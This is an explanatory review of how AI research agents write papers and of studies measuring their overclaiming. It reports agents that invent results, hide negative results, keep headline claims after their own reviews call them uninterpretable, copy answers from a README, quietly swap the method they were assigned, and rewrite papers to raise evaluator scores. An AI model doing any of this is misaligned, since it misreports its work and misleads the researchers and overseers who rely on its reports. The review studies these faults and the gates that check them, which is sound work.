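# Rigour and overstated claims in research papers written by AI agents

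## How AI agents write research papers, and what rigour and overclaiming mean

A research agent is a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, that carries out research by planning and acting over many steps with tools such as a code runner. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as a research agent when it, rather than a person, selects the next action in at least one stage of a study. The model runs inside a scaffold, which is ordinary software that sets the roles, prompts, tools, memory and order of work. Outsiders can best observe these agents in machine learning, where code, experiments and write-ups are all open to inspection. The agents produce papers with tables and references, as a human group would, and many of these papers claim more than the work behind them supports.

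Machines did science before language models existed. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces AI scientists back to Adam, a robot that represented competing hypotheses about yeast genes in formal logic, chose experiments to decide between them and ran them with laboratory robotics. Systems like Adam also recorded their hypotheses and the origin of each result in machine-readable form, so an outsider could audit every claim, as Ding and colleagues point out. A language model instead writes prose, which has no built-in link to the experimental run it describes.

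### One study from start to finish

*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides a research project into eight stages, from the first idea through peer review to posters and talks. To illustrate the main stages, suppose a user gives an agent a one-line instruction to find a better way to train text classifiers on badly labelled data.

The agent searches earlier papers, drafts and ranks several hypotheses, and chooses one about a method it calls loss filtering. After each pass through the training data, this method drops the tenth of the examples on which the classifier does worst, on the assumption that their labels are wrong. The agent then writes a plan to flip a fifth of the training labels in two datasets, one of film reviews and one of news articles, and compare loss filtering with ordinary training (the baseline) on correctly labelled test examples. It will repeat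 the experiment five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a run.

Next, the agent writes the code. The first version crashes, so the agent reads the error message, edits the program and tries again. A crash is harmless because everyone notices it, but Kong and colleagues warn that generated code can also run smoothly while implementing the wrong algorithm.

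The time budget runs out before the experiments finish. Loss filtering on film reviews ends with three seeds instead of five, and the news-article job stops halfway. The code, data, logs and result files left on disk are the study's artifacts. The agent analyses the result files and finds gains over the baseline of 0.2, 1.6 and 2.7 percentage points, which average 1.5.

The agent then writes the manuscript. Its working text contains both the plan, with five seeds and two datasets, and the results, with three seeds and one dataset, and either can end up in the paper. *YouRA* (Woo, Lee and Huang, 2026) attributes much of the problem to keeping the state of the research only in the conversation history, because older parts drop out as the conversation grows and the claims drift away from the experiments. Finally, a language model reviews the manuscript and returns scores and comments, and the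 agent revises. If the reviewing model receives only the manuscript, it has no information about the job that died.

The AI Scientist, which Lu and colleagues published in 2024, made this sequence well known. It ran from idea generation through code, analysis and manuscript to a simulated peer review, at roughly $15 a paper. Its second version, by Yamada and colleagues (2025), replaced the fixed order with a tree search, which tries several variants of an experiment and continues from the promising ones. This also gives an agent more results to choose from when it decides what to report. Later developers have split the stages among specialised agents, let researchers comment between stages, and aimed to produce papers in large numbers. Kong and colleagues record that one system, FARS, produced 100 papers in 228 hours. Kasirzadeh found four methodological pitfalls when she tested the second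 AI Scientist and a similar system, Agent Laboratory, in *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (2025).

### Rigour, overclaiming and fabrication

Rigour is the degree to which a study's design, execution and reporting can support its conclusion. An overclaim is a statement stronger, broader or more certain than its evidence supports. Because an overclaim depends on how a study is described as well as on its evidence, a paper can overstate the results of a rigorous study or describe a weak one accurately.

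Suppose the agent had run the experiment on both datasets with twenty seeds each, tuned the baseline as carefully as its own method, used the test data only once, and found a steady gain of 1.5 points, but then concluded that wrong labels no longer matter in machine learning. The experiment would be careful but the conclusion overstated, and an editor could correct the wording in a minute. Suppose instead that the agent made a single run against an untuned baseline and wrote: "Accuracy rose by 1.5 points in one run; we did not tune the baseline, and the difference may be chance." This experiment is weak, but the report is modest about it. A reader learns almost nothing from it but isn't misled, and only more computing time could improve the study.

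A claim can be true and still be an overclaim. In *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, Li (2026) explicitly treats whether evidence licenses a claim as a question of warrant, not truth. Even if loss filtering works on every kind of text in every language, the agent's three runs on film reviews would not justify that claim.

Fabrication is a different fault again: reporting a result that no run produced. If the agent fills the empty news-article column with a gain of 0.4 points, it has fabricated a result, however modest the number. The practice is common. On MLR-Bench, a set of 201 machine-learning research tasks by Chen and colleagues, coding agents produced fabricated or unverified experimental results in roughly 80% of the cases examined, according to Woo and colleagues, and case studies traced such results to failed programs whose missing output the agents had replaced with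 simulated numbers. (The 80% lumps "unverified" with "fabricated", so the rate of outright invention could be a good deal lower.)

A paper can misreport its results even when every number in it is real. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) studies misattributed numbers and also points to case studies in which agents reported selectively. In the invented study, an agent that credited the film-review gain to the news articles would have misattributed it. An agent that left out the seed with the 0.2-point gain without saying so would have reported selectively, raising the average gain from 1.5 to 2.15 points while every entry in the table remained correct. Both papers would pass a check that only looked for each number somewhere in the logs.

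The developers of The AI Scientist have listed what goes wrong in fully automated pipelines, and *Position* (2026), a paper on AI systems that defend general claims against their own data, repeats the list. On that list, implementation bugs and reliance on shortcuts are failures of rigour, while hallucinated results, invented methods and invented citations are fabrication. Reframing a bug as an insight starts as a failure of rigour and becomes an overclaim when the agent writes it up. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes a cruder form of overclaiming, "overexcitement", in which the agent declares success despite obvious failures. This was one of the recurring faults when agents worked on four research ideas, three of which failed during implementation or evaluation.

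### The four parts of a claim

To say that a sentence is "too strong" does not tell its writer what to change. Li offers a notation that does. A scientific claim *C* has four parts:

*C* = Claim(*h*, *s*, *b*, *m*)

Here *h* is the hypothesis, the proposed relation or mechanism, and *s* is the strength of the assertion. The boundary *b* is the population, dataset or setting for which the claim is meant to hold. The modal status *m* is the standing the writer gives the claim, such as possible, supported, demonstrated or discovered. Li's examples for *s* and *m* overlap ("possible", "supported" and "demonstrated" are in both lists), so anyone using the notation needs a rule to separate them. A workable one is to use *s* for the size and regularity of the effect, and *m* for the verb used to express how well established it is.

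Li's own examples change several parts at once. The table below starts with an inflated sentence from the invented study and changes one part per row, keeping the earlier changes.

| Part changed | The sentence now | Why the record forces the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | We have discovered that loss filtering makes text classifiers far more accurate on badly labelled data, because it removes the wrong labels. | |
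| Boundary *b* | We have discovered that loss filtering makes a film-review classifier far more accurate when a fifth of its training labels are wrong, because it removes the wrong labels. | The news-article job never finished. |
| Strength *s* | We have discovered that loss filtering makes a film-review classifier about 1.5 points more accurate when a fifth of its training labels are wrong, because it removes the wrong labels. | The average gain was 1.5 points. |
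| Hypothesis *h* | We have discovered that loss filtering makes a film-review classifier about 1.5 points more accurate when a fifth of its training labels are wrong. | The agent never counted how many of the dropped examples had wrong labels. |
| Modal status *m* | Three runs suggest that loss filtering makes a film-review classifier about 1.5 points more accurate when a fifth of its training labels are wrong. | Three gains between 0.2 and 2.7 points do not settle the matter. |

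The sentence remains an overclaim until the last row. Claim calibration means matching a claim's strength, scope and certainty to its evidence, so adding "may" or "suggests" is not enough. "Loss filtering may make text classifiers far more accurate" expresses less certainty, but its scope and strength are just as inflated.

Li also writes the mismatch as a difference. Without the subscripts for the field and the evaluator, it reads:

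Δ(*C*, *E*) = ℓ(Req(*C*)) − ℓ(Sup(*E*, *C*))

Req(*C*) is the evidence that the claim requires, Sup(*E*, *C*) is the support that the available evidence *E* gives it, and ℓ is a rule that turns each into a number. A positive Δ means that the required evidence exceeds the support, so the claim is an overclaim. Li calls this excess epistemic debt. An agent can remove it by gathering more evidence, which raises the support, or by weakening the claim, which lowers the requirement. There is no agreed ℓ, and Li presents the number only as a diagnostic aid. The formula is still useful for sorting safeguards into those that improve the experiments and those that weaken the claims.

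What counts as sufficient support depends on the kind of claim. Li ranks claims at seven levels: a bare hypothesis (L0), computational support (L1), a controlled experiment (L2), independent replication (L3), causal mechanism (L4), general knowledge (L5) and practical application (L6). In the inflated sentence, the words "because it removes the wrong labels" make an L4 claim on evidence from the lowest levels. Li estimates that much of the evidence from AI science systems lies around L1 to L3, while public language drifts towards L4 to L6. This estimate is a judgement in a conceptual paper, not a count, but it draws on real cases, including The AI Scientist. The loose claim about that system is that it "autonomously performs scientific discovery". Li thinks the evidence supports a narrower claim, that it automates large parts of producing machine-learning papers and can reach workshop standard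 under constrained conditions.

A paper's title or figures can imply more than its evidence supports, even if every sentence stays within that evidence. Li therefore judges calibration by what a paper implies as well as what it literally states. An automated checker that works sentence by sentence can miss this kind of overclaiming.

### Safeguards within one agent and between agents

Developers have tried to prevent these faults in two ways. Intra-agent reliability covers safeguards that make one agent's own work more dependable, such as self-checks, code repair and tested methods. Inter-agent control lets another agent or a program challenge, block or send back an agent's work. Neither phrase seems to be an established term in the research literature, so both are best read as plain descriptions. "Reliability" also has a narrower published sense. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*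 (2026) includes consistency as one component, meaning that an agent produces similar results under identical conditions, so an agent that overclaims in the same way every time would still count as consistent.

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of agents that investigate how AI models work inside, with both safeguards within an agent and control between agents. The agent that runs the experiments draws on a library of 32 standard methods and does a small sanity check before each full run. In the invented study, it might try loss filtering on a hundred examples and confirm that ten disappear. These are safeguards within an agent, since the same agent does the work and checks it. A separate verification agent then checks whether the reported results trace back to completed experiments and whether supported conclusions survive a change of method, dataset or model.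 If either check fails, the findings go to another agent, which returns the hypothesis or the experiment for revision. This control between agents is a verification gate, a check that work must pass before the next stage may begin or a claim may enter the paper. The controller at a gate can also be a short script instead of a language model, for example one that compares every number in a manuscript with the result files and rejects the paper if any number is missing from them.

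Very often, the model that wrote a draft also reviews it, under a new instruction such as "you are a sceptical reviewer". It is then unclear whether the writer and the reviewer are one agent or two. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) defines an agent by private memory that persists across its turns. By that definition, a critic that keeps its own notes between drafts is an agent, while the same critic called afresh for each draft is only a module, a tool that the system uses.

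Giving the reviewer a fresh context removes only some of the risk of overclaiming. The reviewer no longer sees the writer's plan or the results it was aiming for, but it is still the same model. If that model tends to accept three seeds as sufficient when it writes, it may well accept them when it reviews. The review also has no force if the writer is free to ignore the objections. It therefore makes sense to count self-review under a new role as a safeguard within the agent unless the reviewer works from its own context, can open the artifacts and can stop the paper. Even then, the shared model weakens the review. Wang and colleagues built something close to this stronger version. In their case studies, all four specialised agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7, but each worked in an isolated context and exchanged files with the others, and a different model, GPT-5.4, added an independent review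 before any revision.

*Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation* argues that knowing how many agents a system has, which tools it uses and how autonomous it is does not tell a reader what can verify the claims it helps to make.

### Ablations and AI judges

Evidence that a safeguard helps usually comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system and measures what changes. The result depends heavily on what the experimenters measure. When Wang and colleagues removed a knowledge graph of 13,000 earlier studies from their system, its hypotheses covered a narrower range of ideas. This is good evidence that the graph broadens the search, but it doesn't show whether the resulting papers are true. Woo and colleagues removed each of four components of their system in turn, and each time the overall quality score, which AI judges assigned, fell significantly.

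An AI judge is a language model that scores or checks a paper. The scores in *YouRA* show that such judges can tell good prose from good science to some degree. Woo and colleagues compared three research systems, each running on three language models, over ten tasks, and averaged the marks of four judges on a scale from 1 to 10. The nine combinations scored between 6.38 and 7.78 for clarity and between 2.48 and 4.92 for soundness. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the benchmark's own agent scored higher than the second AI Scientist for clarity (7.42 against 6.72), but its papers were less sound (2.48 against 3.45) and received a lower overall mark.

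In manuscript-only review, a judge gets the paper without its artifacts, meaning the code, logs and results. Suppose two papers report the same film-review runs. The honest one reports three seeds, one dataset and an unsteady gain. The other reports five seeds, two datasets and a steady gain, with the missing numbers made up. A judge with only the text could reasonably give the second paper a higher mark, because it looks more rigorous. Artifact-aware review, in which the judge also gets the artifacts, can in principle expose the difference but does not guarantee it. Woo and colleagues cite a benchmark by Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) on which even the best models detected fewer than half of the real discrepancies between papers and their code.

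Another problem arises when an agent revises its paper to raise an evaluator's score. Akhbari distinguishes the true quality of research, which nobody can compute, from the evaluator's score, which is a proxy for it, and notes that the score is the part of the system most open to gaming because the system optimises it directly. A rising score is therefore hard to interpret. Kong and colleagues mention ARIS, a workflow that raised a draft's score from 5.0 to 7.5 overnight while running more than 20 experiments, pruning unsupported claims and repeatedly rewriting the text. The experiments and pruning ought to make a paper more truthful, but the rewriting may only make it more appealing to the evaluator, and the score alone cannot be used to tell how much of the gain came from each.

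Automating more of the evaluation makes this worse. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) considers tests in which software generates the tasks, simulates the environment and judges the outcome. It argues that moderate faults at each layer can compound, making the result far less valid than any one layer would suggest. Evidence that agents' reports are unreliable calls for the same caution. According to *Beyond fabrication*, that evidence comes almost entirely from expert review or a single AI judge, and those verdicts have been validated, if at all, only for whole submissions rather than individual claims.

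Reviewers often cannot check a run for themselves. Of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% had public seeds or execution traces, which are needed to reproduce a run. Without them, a reviewer can read the program that should have produced the news-article column but cannot tell whether it did.

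## Two studies of agents' working records: problems noticed but not acted on

When an agent's logs, code and data survive, an outsider can compare what the agent found with what it reported. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 800 research runs. The most common fault was that an agent identified a serious flaw in its own study and wrote it down, but delivered its conclusion unchanged.

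The 100 tasks come from published papers in seven scientific fields. For each task, the agent received a summary of earlier research and an open problem, but not the original paper's method or findings. Thirty tasks had a measurable target, such as an error rate to beat. The other 70 were open-ended, so the environment gave the agent no feedback on whether its approach was sound. Eight models attempted every task once, making up the 800 runs. Six of them, including Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, worked inside the scaffold Claude Code, while GPT-5 mini used Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash used Gemini CLI. Each agent was supposed to go from idea to report without human help and then review its own report.

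### Coding the 800 records

Experts began by reading complete runs without a checklist and noting every failure they saw. They eventually sorted these failures into 45 patterns. Three experts labelled 50 runs independently and sharpened the definitions over five rounds, until their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.85. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance: 0 is what chance alone would produce, and 1 is perfect agreement.)

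Reading all 800 runs this closely would have cost too much, so an AI judge, Claude Opus 5, took over. It worked as an agent with access to each run's report, code, logs and data, and could run code to check suspicious numbers. It first wrote a free-form analysis in which it had to support every fault with concrete evidence, such as a line in a log. A second pass then matched each fault to one of the 45 patterns, or to none.

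On the 50 runs that the experts had labelled, the judge agreed with them at a kappa of 0.75 and found 81% of the patterns they had marked. A single model call given only the transcript reached a kappa of 0.53 and found 64%. Fei and colleagues take this as evidence that a judge needs the artifacts. They are probably right, but their judge also had a detailed rubric and many more steps, so the artifacts may not explain the whole difference.

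The table shows six of the patterns. One run can appear in several rows, and the counts leave out cases that the judge raised only with qualifications.

| Pattern | Runs (of 800) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent identified a severe flaw in its review and did not fix it | 660 | 82.5% |
| The agent exaggerated its findings or concealed negative results | 625 | 78.1% |
| The agent missed a fatal flaw in its final check | 502 | 62.8% |
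| The agent omitted critical limitations | 498 | 62.2% |
| The agent invented citations or experimental steps | 312 | 39.0% |
| The agent invented results | 125 | 15.6% |

Several features of the method probably raise these numbers. The judge had to report at least 28 faults in an ordinary run, and if an automatic checker rejected its analysis, the next version needed at least five more. The judge also had to count any flaw that an agent had named but not corrected as a problem, which is the definition of the most frequent pattern. The form that agents filled in had a slot for the study's weakest point. Since every study has one, almost any completed run contained a written self-criticism, and the judge had to decide which were severe. Fei and colleagues are less confident in this pattern because it requires a judgement about the agent's reasoning, and they report the judge's accuracy only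 for all patterns together. I would not rely on the 82.5% figure, but it would have to be very wrong for the fault to be rare.

Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, since the same judge applied the same quota to all of them. Overclaiming was among the ten most frequent patterns for every model. Invented results varied much more, from 3 runs in 100 for each of the two Claude models to 36 in 100 for Qwen3.7-Max. Better models therefore seem to invent fewer results but still overclaim, although the judge is also a Claude model and might be lenient towards the other Claude models. The 15.6% is far below the roughly 80% on MLR-Bench, but the MLR-Bench figure also covers unverified results and comes from different tasks and models.

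### A broken baseline and an unchanged abstract

In one run, an agent wrote a correct criticism of its own study and still overclaimed. The agent was testing whether a light, interpretable model could forecast the energy load of heating and cooling systems better than a deep neural network.

The agent started well by downloading a real dataset and splitting it by date, so that no model trained on data from the period it was supposed to predict. It trained an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, as its baseline and compared it with two generalised additive models, which add up a separate simple curve for each input. The smaller additive model beat the LSTM by 22.4%, and this became the headline result.

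The LSTM, however, had barely learned anything. Its *R*² was 0.076, where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The agent noted that such networks typically score above 0.6. In the review section of its report, it wrote that the baseline was almost certainly broken and that "the headline finding is therefore uninterpretable". It could have retrained the LSTM or compared its model with a naive forecast that repeats the last value, but it did neither. The abstract still opens with the 22.4%.

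The 22.4% is calculated correctly, so a script that compares the paper's numbers with the result files would pass it, but it comes from a comparison with an LSTM that had failed to train. In Li's terms, the agent could have raised the support for its claim by fixing this baseline, or lowered what the claim required by reporting the failure and saying that the comparison showed nothing. All runs had limits on time and tokens, and Fei and colleagues did not check whether failures became more common as the budget ran out. A lack of budget might excuse the missing experiment, but rewriting the first sentence of the abstract would have taken very little time and few tokens.

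Claude Opus 4.8 did something similar in a chemistry run. It reported that its model separated two mirror-image forms of a molecule by about 2.0 kcal/mol, while a control gave exactly 0.0. In its own review, it noted that the way it had sampled the control guaranteed a zero, and that individual energies scattered by about 9 kcal/mol. It still called the difference "robust" in its conclusion, and the automatic grader gave the run full marks.

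### Why noticing an error doesn't fix it

The same model writes the self-review in the same run as the rest of the report. In these scaffolds, no step sent the abstract back for correction based on the review's verdict. The review worked like a compiler warning, which appears on the screen but doesn't stop the program from building. The agent had to deliver a report that contained a review, and a report with a damning review met that requirement.

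Poor judgement may also be part of the problem, since *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that agents could not tell when to act on substantive feedback. The agents' reviews also missed a fatal flaw in 502 of the 800 runs. Since 660 runs contained a flaw that the agent named but did not fix, at least 362 runs contained both kinds of flaw.

Fei and colleagues propose several remedies:

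- Before a report goes out, the system should require a comparison between the report and the files in the run's own directory.
- If the agent writes that its own result is uninterpretable, the system should refuse the report until the agent changes either the result or the claim.
- A check outside the agent's control should establish whether the method supports the conclusion.

The last remedy is for shortcuts that the agent never flags as a problem. In one run, an agent had to learn the solutions of differential equations from training data. For one equation, it found the exact solution in the task's README file and submitted that formula without opening the data. The formula's error was close to zero, and comparing the report with the files would have revealed nothing wrong, because the agent openly described what it had done. Fei and colleagues also concede that such checks cannot detect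 some failures. If an agent never considers a second hypothesis, nothing in the run could reveal the omission.

They tested none of these remedies. The refusal rule looks promising on their data, because a system that acted on the agent's harshest verdicts would seldom block a sound paper. The judge found only three runs in which an agent's review of its own work reported a flaw that didn't exist, though the true number could be higher, because a judge that is itself required to find faults may accept criticism too readily.

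I see two problems with this rule. First, someone has to decide which admitted weaknesses are serious enough to stop a report, because no report would get through if all of them counted. Second, the rule gives the agent a reason to review its own work less strictly. An agent that retries after each refusal could get its paper through by deleting the word "uninterpretable", and the reader would then lose the warning. The rule would be much harder to evade if the verdict came from a reviewer that the writing agent could not edit.

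Fei and colleagues conclude that the underlying deficit is in the models and not in any particular scaffold, because the same patterns recur in all eight combinations of model and scaffold. Their design can't establish this. They say that running one model in several scaffolds would separate the two influences, but each of their models ran in only one. All three scaffolds also let an agent ignore its own review, so the recurring patterns could come from the models or from this shared lack of a safeguard.

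### More than 25,000 runs in two scaffolds

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, varied the model and the scaffold separately, running three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B) in two scaffolds across eight scientific domains, for more than 25,000 runs in total. In some domains the agent mainly had to carry out a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. In others it had to identify something unknown, such as which ions were in a solution, by choosing tests and revising its guesses. The agents submitted answers rather than papers, so the study covers how they handled evidence but not how they wrote it up.

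Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the reasoning steps in a sample of runs, using categories such as hypothesis, test, evidence and judgement, and linked the steps that depended on each other. In 68% of these records, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. In only 26% did the agent change its mind in response to contrary evidence. In a check of 25 records, the labels matched human annotators' labels about 96% of the time.

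One agent retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, but guessed without consulting it. Another proposed a molecule that should have produced a signal from six hydrogen atoms, but the measured spectrum showed only three. The agent noted the mismatch and submitted the molecule anyway, the same fault as in the energy forecast.

The finding that agents often leave evidence unused looks solid, but the exact rate of 68% does not. The labelling rules counted every tool response as evidence, presumably including routine ones, some of which an agent can ignore without harm. This might explain why the rate was highest (82%) in the procedural domains, where the agents performed best, and lowest (60%) where they had to test hypotheses. An appendix also gives a rate of 88% for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. If each model supplied a third of the records, an overall rate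 of 68% would mean a rate of only about 28% for GPT-OSS-120B, which would be surprisingly far below the other two.

### What the 1.5% measures

Ríos-García and colleagues also asked how much of the agents' success depended on the model and how much on the scaffold. They fitted a formula of roughly this form, in which *p* is the probability of success:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = constant + ability of the model + scaffold + detail of the tool descriptions + difficulty of the task

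Each term's value varies between runs. Its variance is the average squared distance of those values from their mean, and its share is that variance as a percentage of the total for all the terms. The scaffold's share was only 1.5%. The abstract attributes 41.4% to the base model (the language model without its scaffold). The main text attributes the same 41.4% more narrowly to reasoning ability, which the researchers estimated from separate sets of questions, and an appendix gives 45.2% for knowledge and reasoning together.

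A factor's share of the variance depends on what the experimenters chose to compare. For example, model A might succeed in 81% of runs with one scaffold and 79% with another, while model B succeeds in 21% and 19%. The model averages lie 30 points either side of the overall mean, and the scaffold averages lie 1 point either side. The variances are 900 and 1, so the scaffold's share is about 0.1%. If model B instead scored 80% and 78%, the scaffold would still make a difference of 2 points, but its share would be 80%, because the two models would be nearly equal. A small share can therefore mean that the models were very unequal, as they were here, even if changing the scaffold has a large effect. GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) are more than a year apart.

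The formula also gives each scaffold a single effect for all models, so it has no way to represent a scaffold that helps one model and not another. The published scores suggest that this matters. Ríos-García and colleagues list 17 task-level scores for each combination of model and scaffold, and a simple average of each set gives the following:

| Model | ReAct | Structured tool calling |
| --- | --- | --- |
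| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.04 | 0.32 |

The scaffold made little difference on average for the first two models, but GPT-OSS-120B was by far the weakest of the three in one scaffold and better than GPT-4o in the other. On one task, building a surface for a catalysis study, its score went from 0.00 to 1.00.

The reason is probably formatting errors. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and its tool calls as one stream of tagged text, and it can't act if it gets the tags wrong. In structured tool calling, the model provider's interface extracts the tool call. Human annotators found 100 syntax errors by GPT-4o under ReAct and 20 under tool calling, which fits this explanation, though they did not annotate GPT-OSS-120B.

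The 1.5% therefore comes from comparing two ways of formatting a tool call. Both scaffolds run the same loop, in which the model acts, reads the result and continues until it gives an answer or reaches a limit. As described, neither has a separate reviewer or a rule that can reject an answer, so the experiment does not test verification gates.

Ríos-García and colleagues also tested what they call an extreme form of scaffolding, in which they replayed part of an earlier successful run into an agent's history and let the agent continue from there. In a machine-learning task, the first one or two steps were enough to raise the success rate above its usual level. When agents had to identify molecules or ions, or plan a chemical synthesis, they improved only if they took over one or two steps before the end. Replaying late steps from a failed run cut success in the identification tasks to 12%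 or less. This is good evidence that hints don't make a model reason better about hard problems, and that an agent that inherits faulty reasoning rarely recovers from it. But a replayed history only gives the agent information, which it can still ignore.

Their conclusion that scaffold engineering alone cannot repair these failures is therefore broader than the evidence supports. In Li's notation, the boundary *b* should be the two scaffolds and the replayed histories that they tested. Their own discussion gives a reason to expect more from other scaffolds. They observe that peer review, replication and the fear of losing a reputation enforce good habits in human scientists, and that agents face no such constraints. A gate would impose one, and it could be useful without improving the model's reasoning. The agent in the energy study had already reached the right verdict, so a gate would only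 have had to keep the 22.4% out of the abstract.

For now, the two studies support a fairly strong claim that current models often fail to use their own evidence when nothing forces them to. They don't show whether a scaffold could force them to. An experiment to settle this would have the same models do the same tasks with and without a binding gate. Experts would then count the unsupported claims in the resulting papers without knowing which ones were written with the gate. The YouRA ablation came closer to this design, but it used AI judges instead of experts.

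### Four attempts with people in the loop

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, by Trehan and Chopra, describes four research attempts in which the agents tended to declare success too soon and much of the pressure to act on problems came from people. In one attempt, the agent was supposed to combine two methods for planning in a simulated world, but it ran into limits on its computing service after 1% of the training steps. It then said it would rewrite the program around a simpler standard method, which it described as "vastly more efficient" and in line with the latest research. The new program would no longer have tested the original idea.

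One agent in the system checked whether each experiment really tested its hypothesis and whether the statistics were valid. If an experiment failed, a revision agent could send the work back, but this agent rarely ran because the researchers stopped most of the failed experiments themselves.

The one attempt that succeeded became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. The paper reported a negative result, and its human reviewer called it technically sound. Before submission, the researchers edited the draft with Claude Code in two rounds, the second to tone down overoptimistic claims, so the published paper can't show how well the agents would have calibrated its claims on their own. Four attempts are also too few to estimate a failure rate.

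## AutoResearchClaw and SAGE: debate, repair and failure analysis

The agents that Fei and colleagues studied could criticise their own work and then ignore the criticism. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, May 2026) describes a system that makes this harder. The system takes a research idea through 23 stages to a finished paper. Critics with assigned roles question the work, a repair loop handles crashes, and a program can reject the paper if it contains a number that no experiment produced.

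### From debate to a finished paper

Before the experiments, three agents debate what to test. An Innovator proposes risky hypotheses, a Pragmatist checks whether they fit the hardware and time budget, and a Contrarian looks for weaknesses. A synthesizer then condenses the debate into two to four hypotheses that an experiment could refute. After the experiments, an Optimist, a Skeptic and a Methodologist debate the results, and a synthesizer separates supported conclusions from unsupported ones. Debate is a borderline safeguard because the roles challenge one another, as in control between agents, but run on the same model and cannot stop the study.

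Automatic checks next look for suspicious features in the code, such as two supposedly different methods with identical code or a result typed directly into the program. The experiment then runs without network access, so the code can't download ready-made results. A read-only module records the measurements, so the code can't redefine its own score. These restrictions are controls that a program places on the agent. If the experiment crashes, a repair loop fixes the code, which is a safeguard within the agent.

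Once it has results, the system decides whether to write the paper, refine the experiment, or record the failure and go back to choosing a hypothesis. It can refine up to ten times and go back up to twice. This safeguard is also internal to the agent, because the system judges its own evidence.

Verified reporting is the clearest case of a control outside the writing agent. A program stores every measured value in a registry, under the experimental condition that produced it, and fills the paper's tables from that registry. The writing agent can read the registry but not change it. After the model writes the draft, the program extracts each number from the text and looks for a match in the registry. It rejects the draft if the abstract, experiments or results section contains an unmatched number, and replaces unmatched numbers elsewhere with a visible placeholder. The system also looks up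 references in four scholarly databases and removes any it classifies as hallucinated.

The system also stops before drafting a paper when it has no usable measurement. Of 70 complete runs in one experiment, 13 produced no valid paper, and 11 of those stopped at this point. But the registry covers only numbers, and the prompts may encourage bolder wording, since several stages share a text fragment named "anti_hedging_rules".

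After each run, the system stores lessons from its failures and adds them to the prompts of later runs, which is again a safeguard within the agent. A lesson of severity *s* that is *t* days old has the weight

*w* = *s* × 2^(−*t*/30)

so a lesson with severity 0.8 counts for 0.4 after a month and 0.2 after two.

People can intervene in several modes. In CoPilot mode, they comment at six points, including the hypotheses, the experimental design and the draft. Over ten topics, papers from this mode averaged 7.27 on a scale from 1 to 10, against 4.03 without intervention and 5.19 when the system asked for approval at every stage. However, Liu and colleagues used scripted expert comments instead of live researchers, and on one topic the script told the system to check for exactly the fault that had ruined the unassisted run. The 7.27 therefore reflects well-aimed advice, and a researcher who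 didn't know where the run would fail might not help as much.

### The ablation on ten topics

Liu and colleagues removed one component at a time and ran each version without human help. They ran every version three times on each topic and kept only the highest-scoring result (best-of-N with N = 3).

| Version | Type of safeguard removed | Topics completed | Mean quality | Papers scoring 5 or more |
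| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | None | 10 | 5.62 | 3 |
| No debate | Borderline | 10 | 4.25 | 1 |
| No code repair | Within the agent | 6 | 4.83 | 1 |
| No lessons from earlier runs | Within the agent | 9 | 5.14 | 2 |
| No verified reporting | Program controlling the agent | 10 | 5.48 | 5 |

Removing debate lowered quality by 1.37 points (*p* = 0.003, though Liu and colleagues don't name the test). Without repair, the system completed six topics instead of ten. Without lessons from earlier runs, quality fell by 0.48 points and the system completed one fewer topic.

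The protocol measures the system at its best, so users should expect worse results from a single run. In the separate experiment on human intervention, the full system without human help completed eight of ten topics in single runs and averaged the 4.03 mentioned above.

The protocol may even understate the benefit of repair. If each run has the same chance *p* of finishing, the chance that at least one of three finishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)³. An 80% chance per run therefore gives a 99% chance over three runs, while finishing six topics out of ten corresponds to a chance of only about 26% per run. This calculation is rough because topics differ in difficulty, but it suggests that repair makes a larger difference to a single run than the fall from ten topics to six implies.

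For debate, the bias could go the other way. Keeping the best of three runs tends to give a higher score when runs vary more, and a debate between an Innovator and a Contrarian probably makes them vary more. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Variation alone could explain the loss of 1.37 points only if removing debate reduced the standard deviation by about 1.6 points, which is a lot on this scale. Debate therefore probably improves the average paper too, though perhaps by less than 1.37 points.

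The quality averages also depend heavily on a few papers. Seven of the full system's ten papers scored below 5, so the other three must have averaged more than 7 to bring the mean to 5.62. The averages cover only completed topics, so the 4.83 for the version without repair comes from the six topics it completed, which were probably easier. The 0.48-point difference attributed to lessons is even weaker evidence, because it has no significance test and compares nine topics with ten.

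### Were the papers more truthful?

When Liu and colleagues removed verified reporting, the number of papers scoring 5 or more rose from three to five, but a manual inspection found that three of those five contained values that appeared in no measurement record. They found no such values in the papers from the other versions. This is good evidence that verified reporting keeps invented numbers out. But because papers with invented results can still score 5 or more, the scores in the table's other rows can't show whether debate or repair makes papers more truthful.

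The inspection was a narrow test of truthfulness. It covered only the best-scoring paper for each topic and looked for the same fault that the gate is built to block, so the gate was very likely to do well. Nobody counted conclusions that went beyond the data. In a separate comparison of experiments, the AI judges had to penalise invented numbers and conclusions that contradicted the data, but those penalties went into a combined score.

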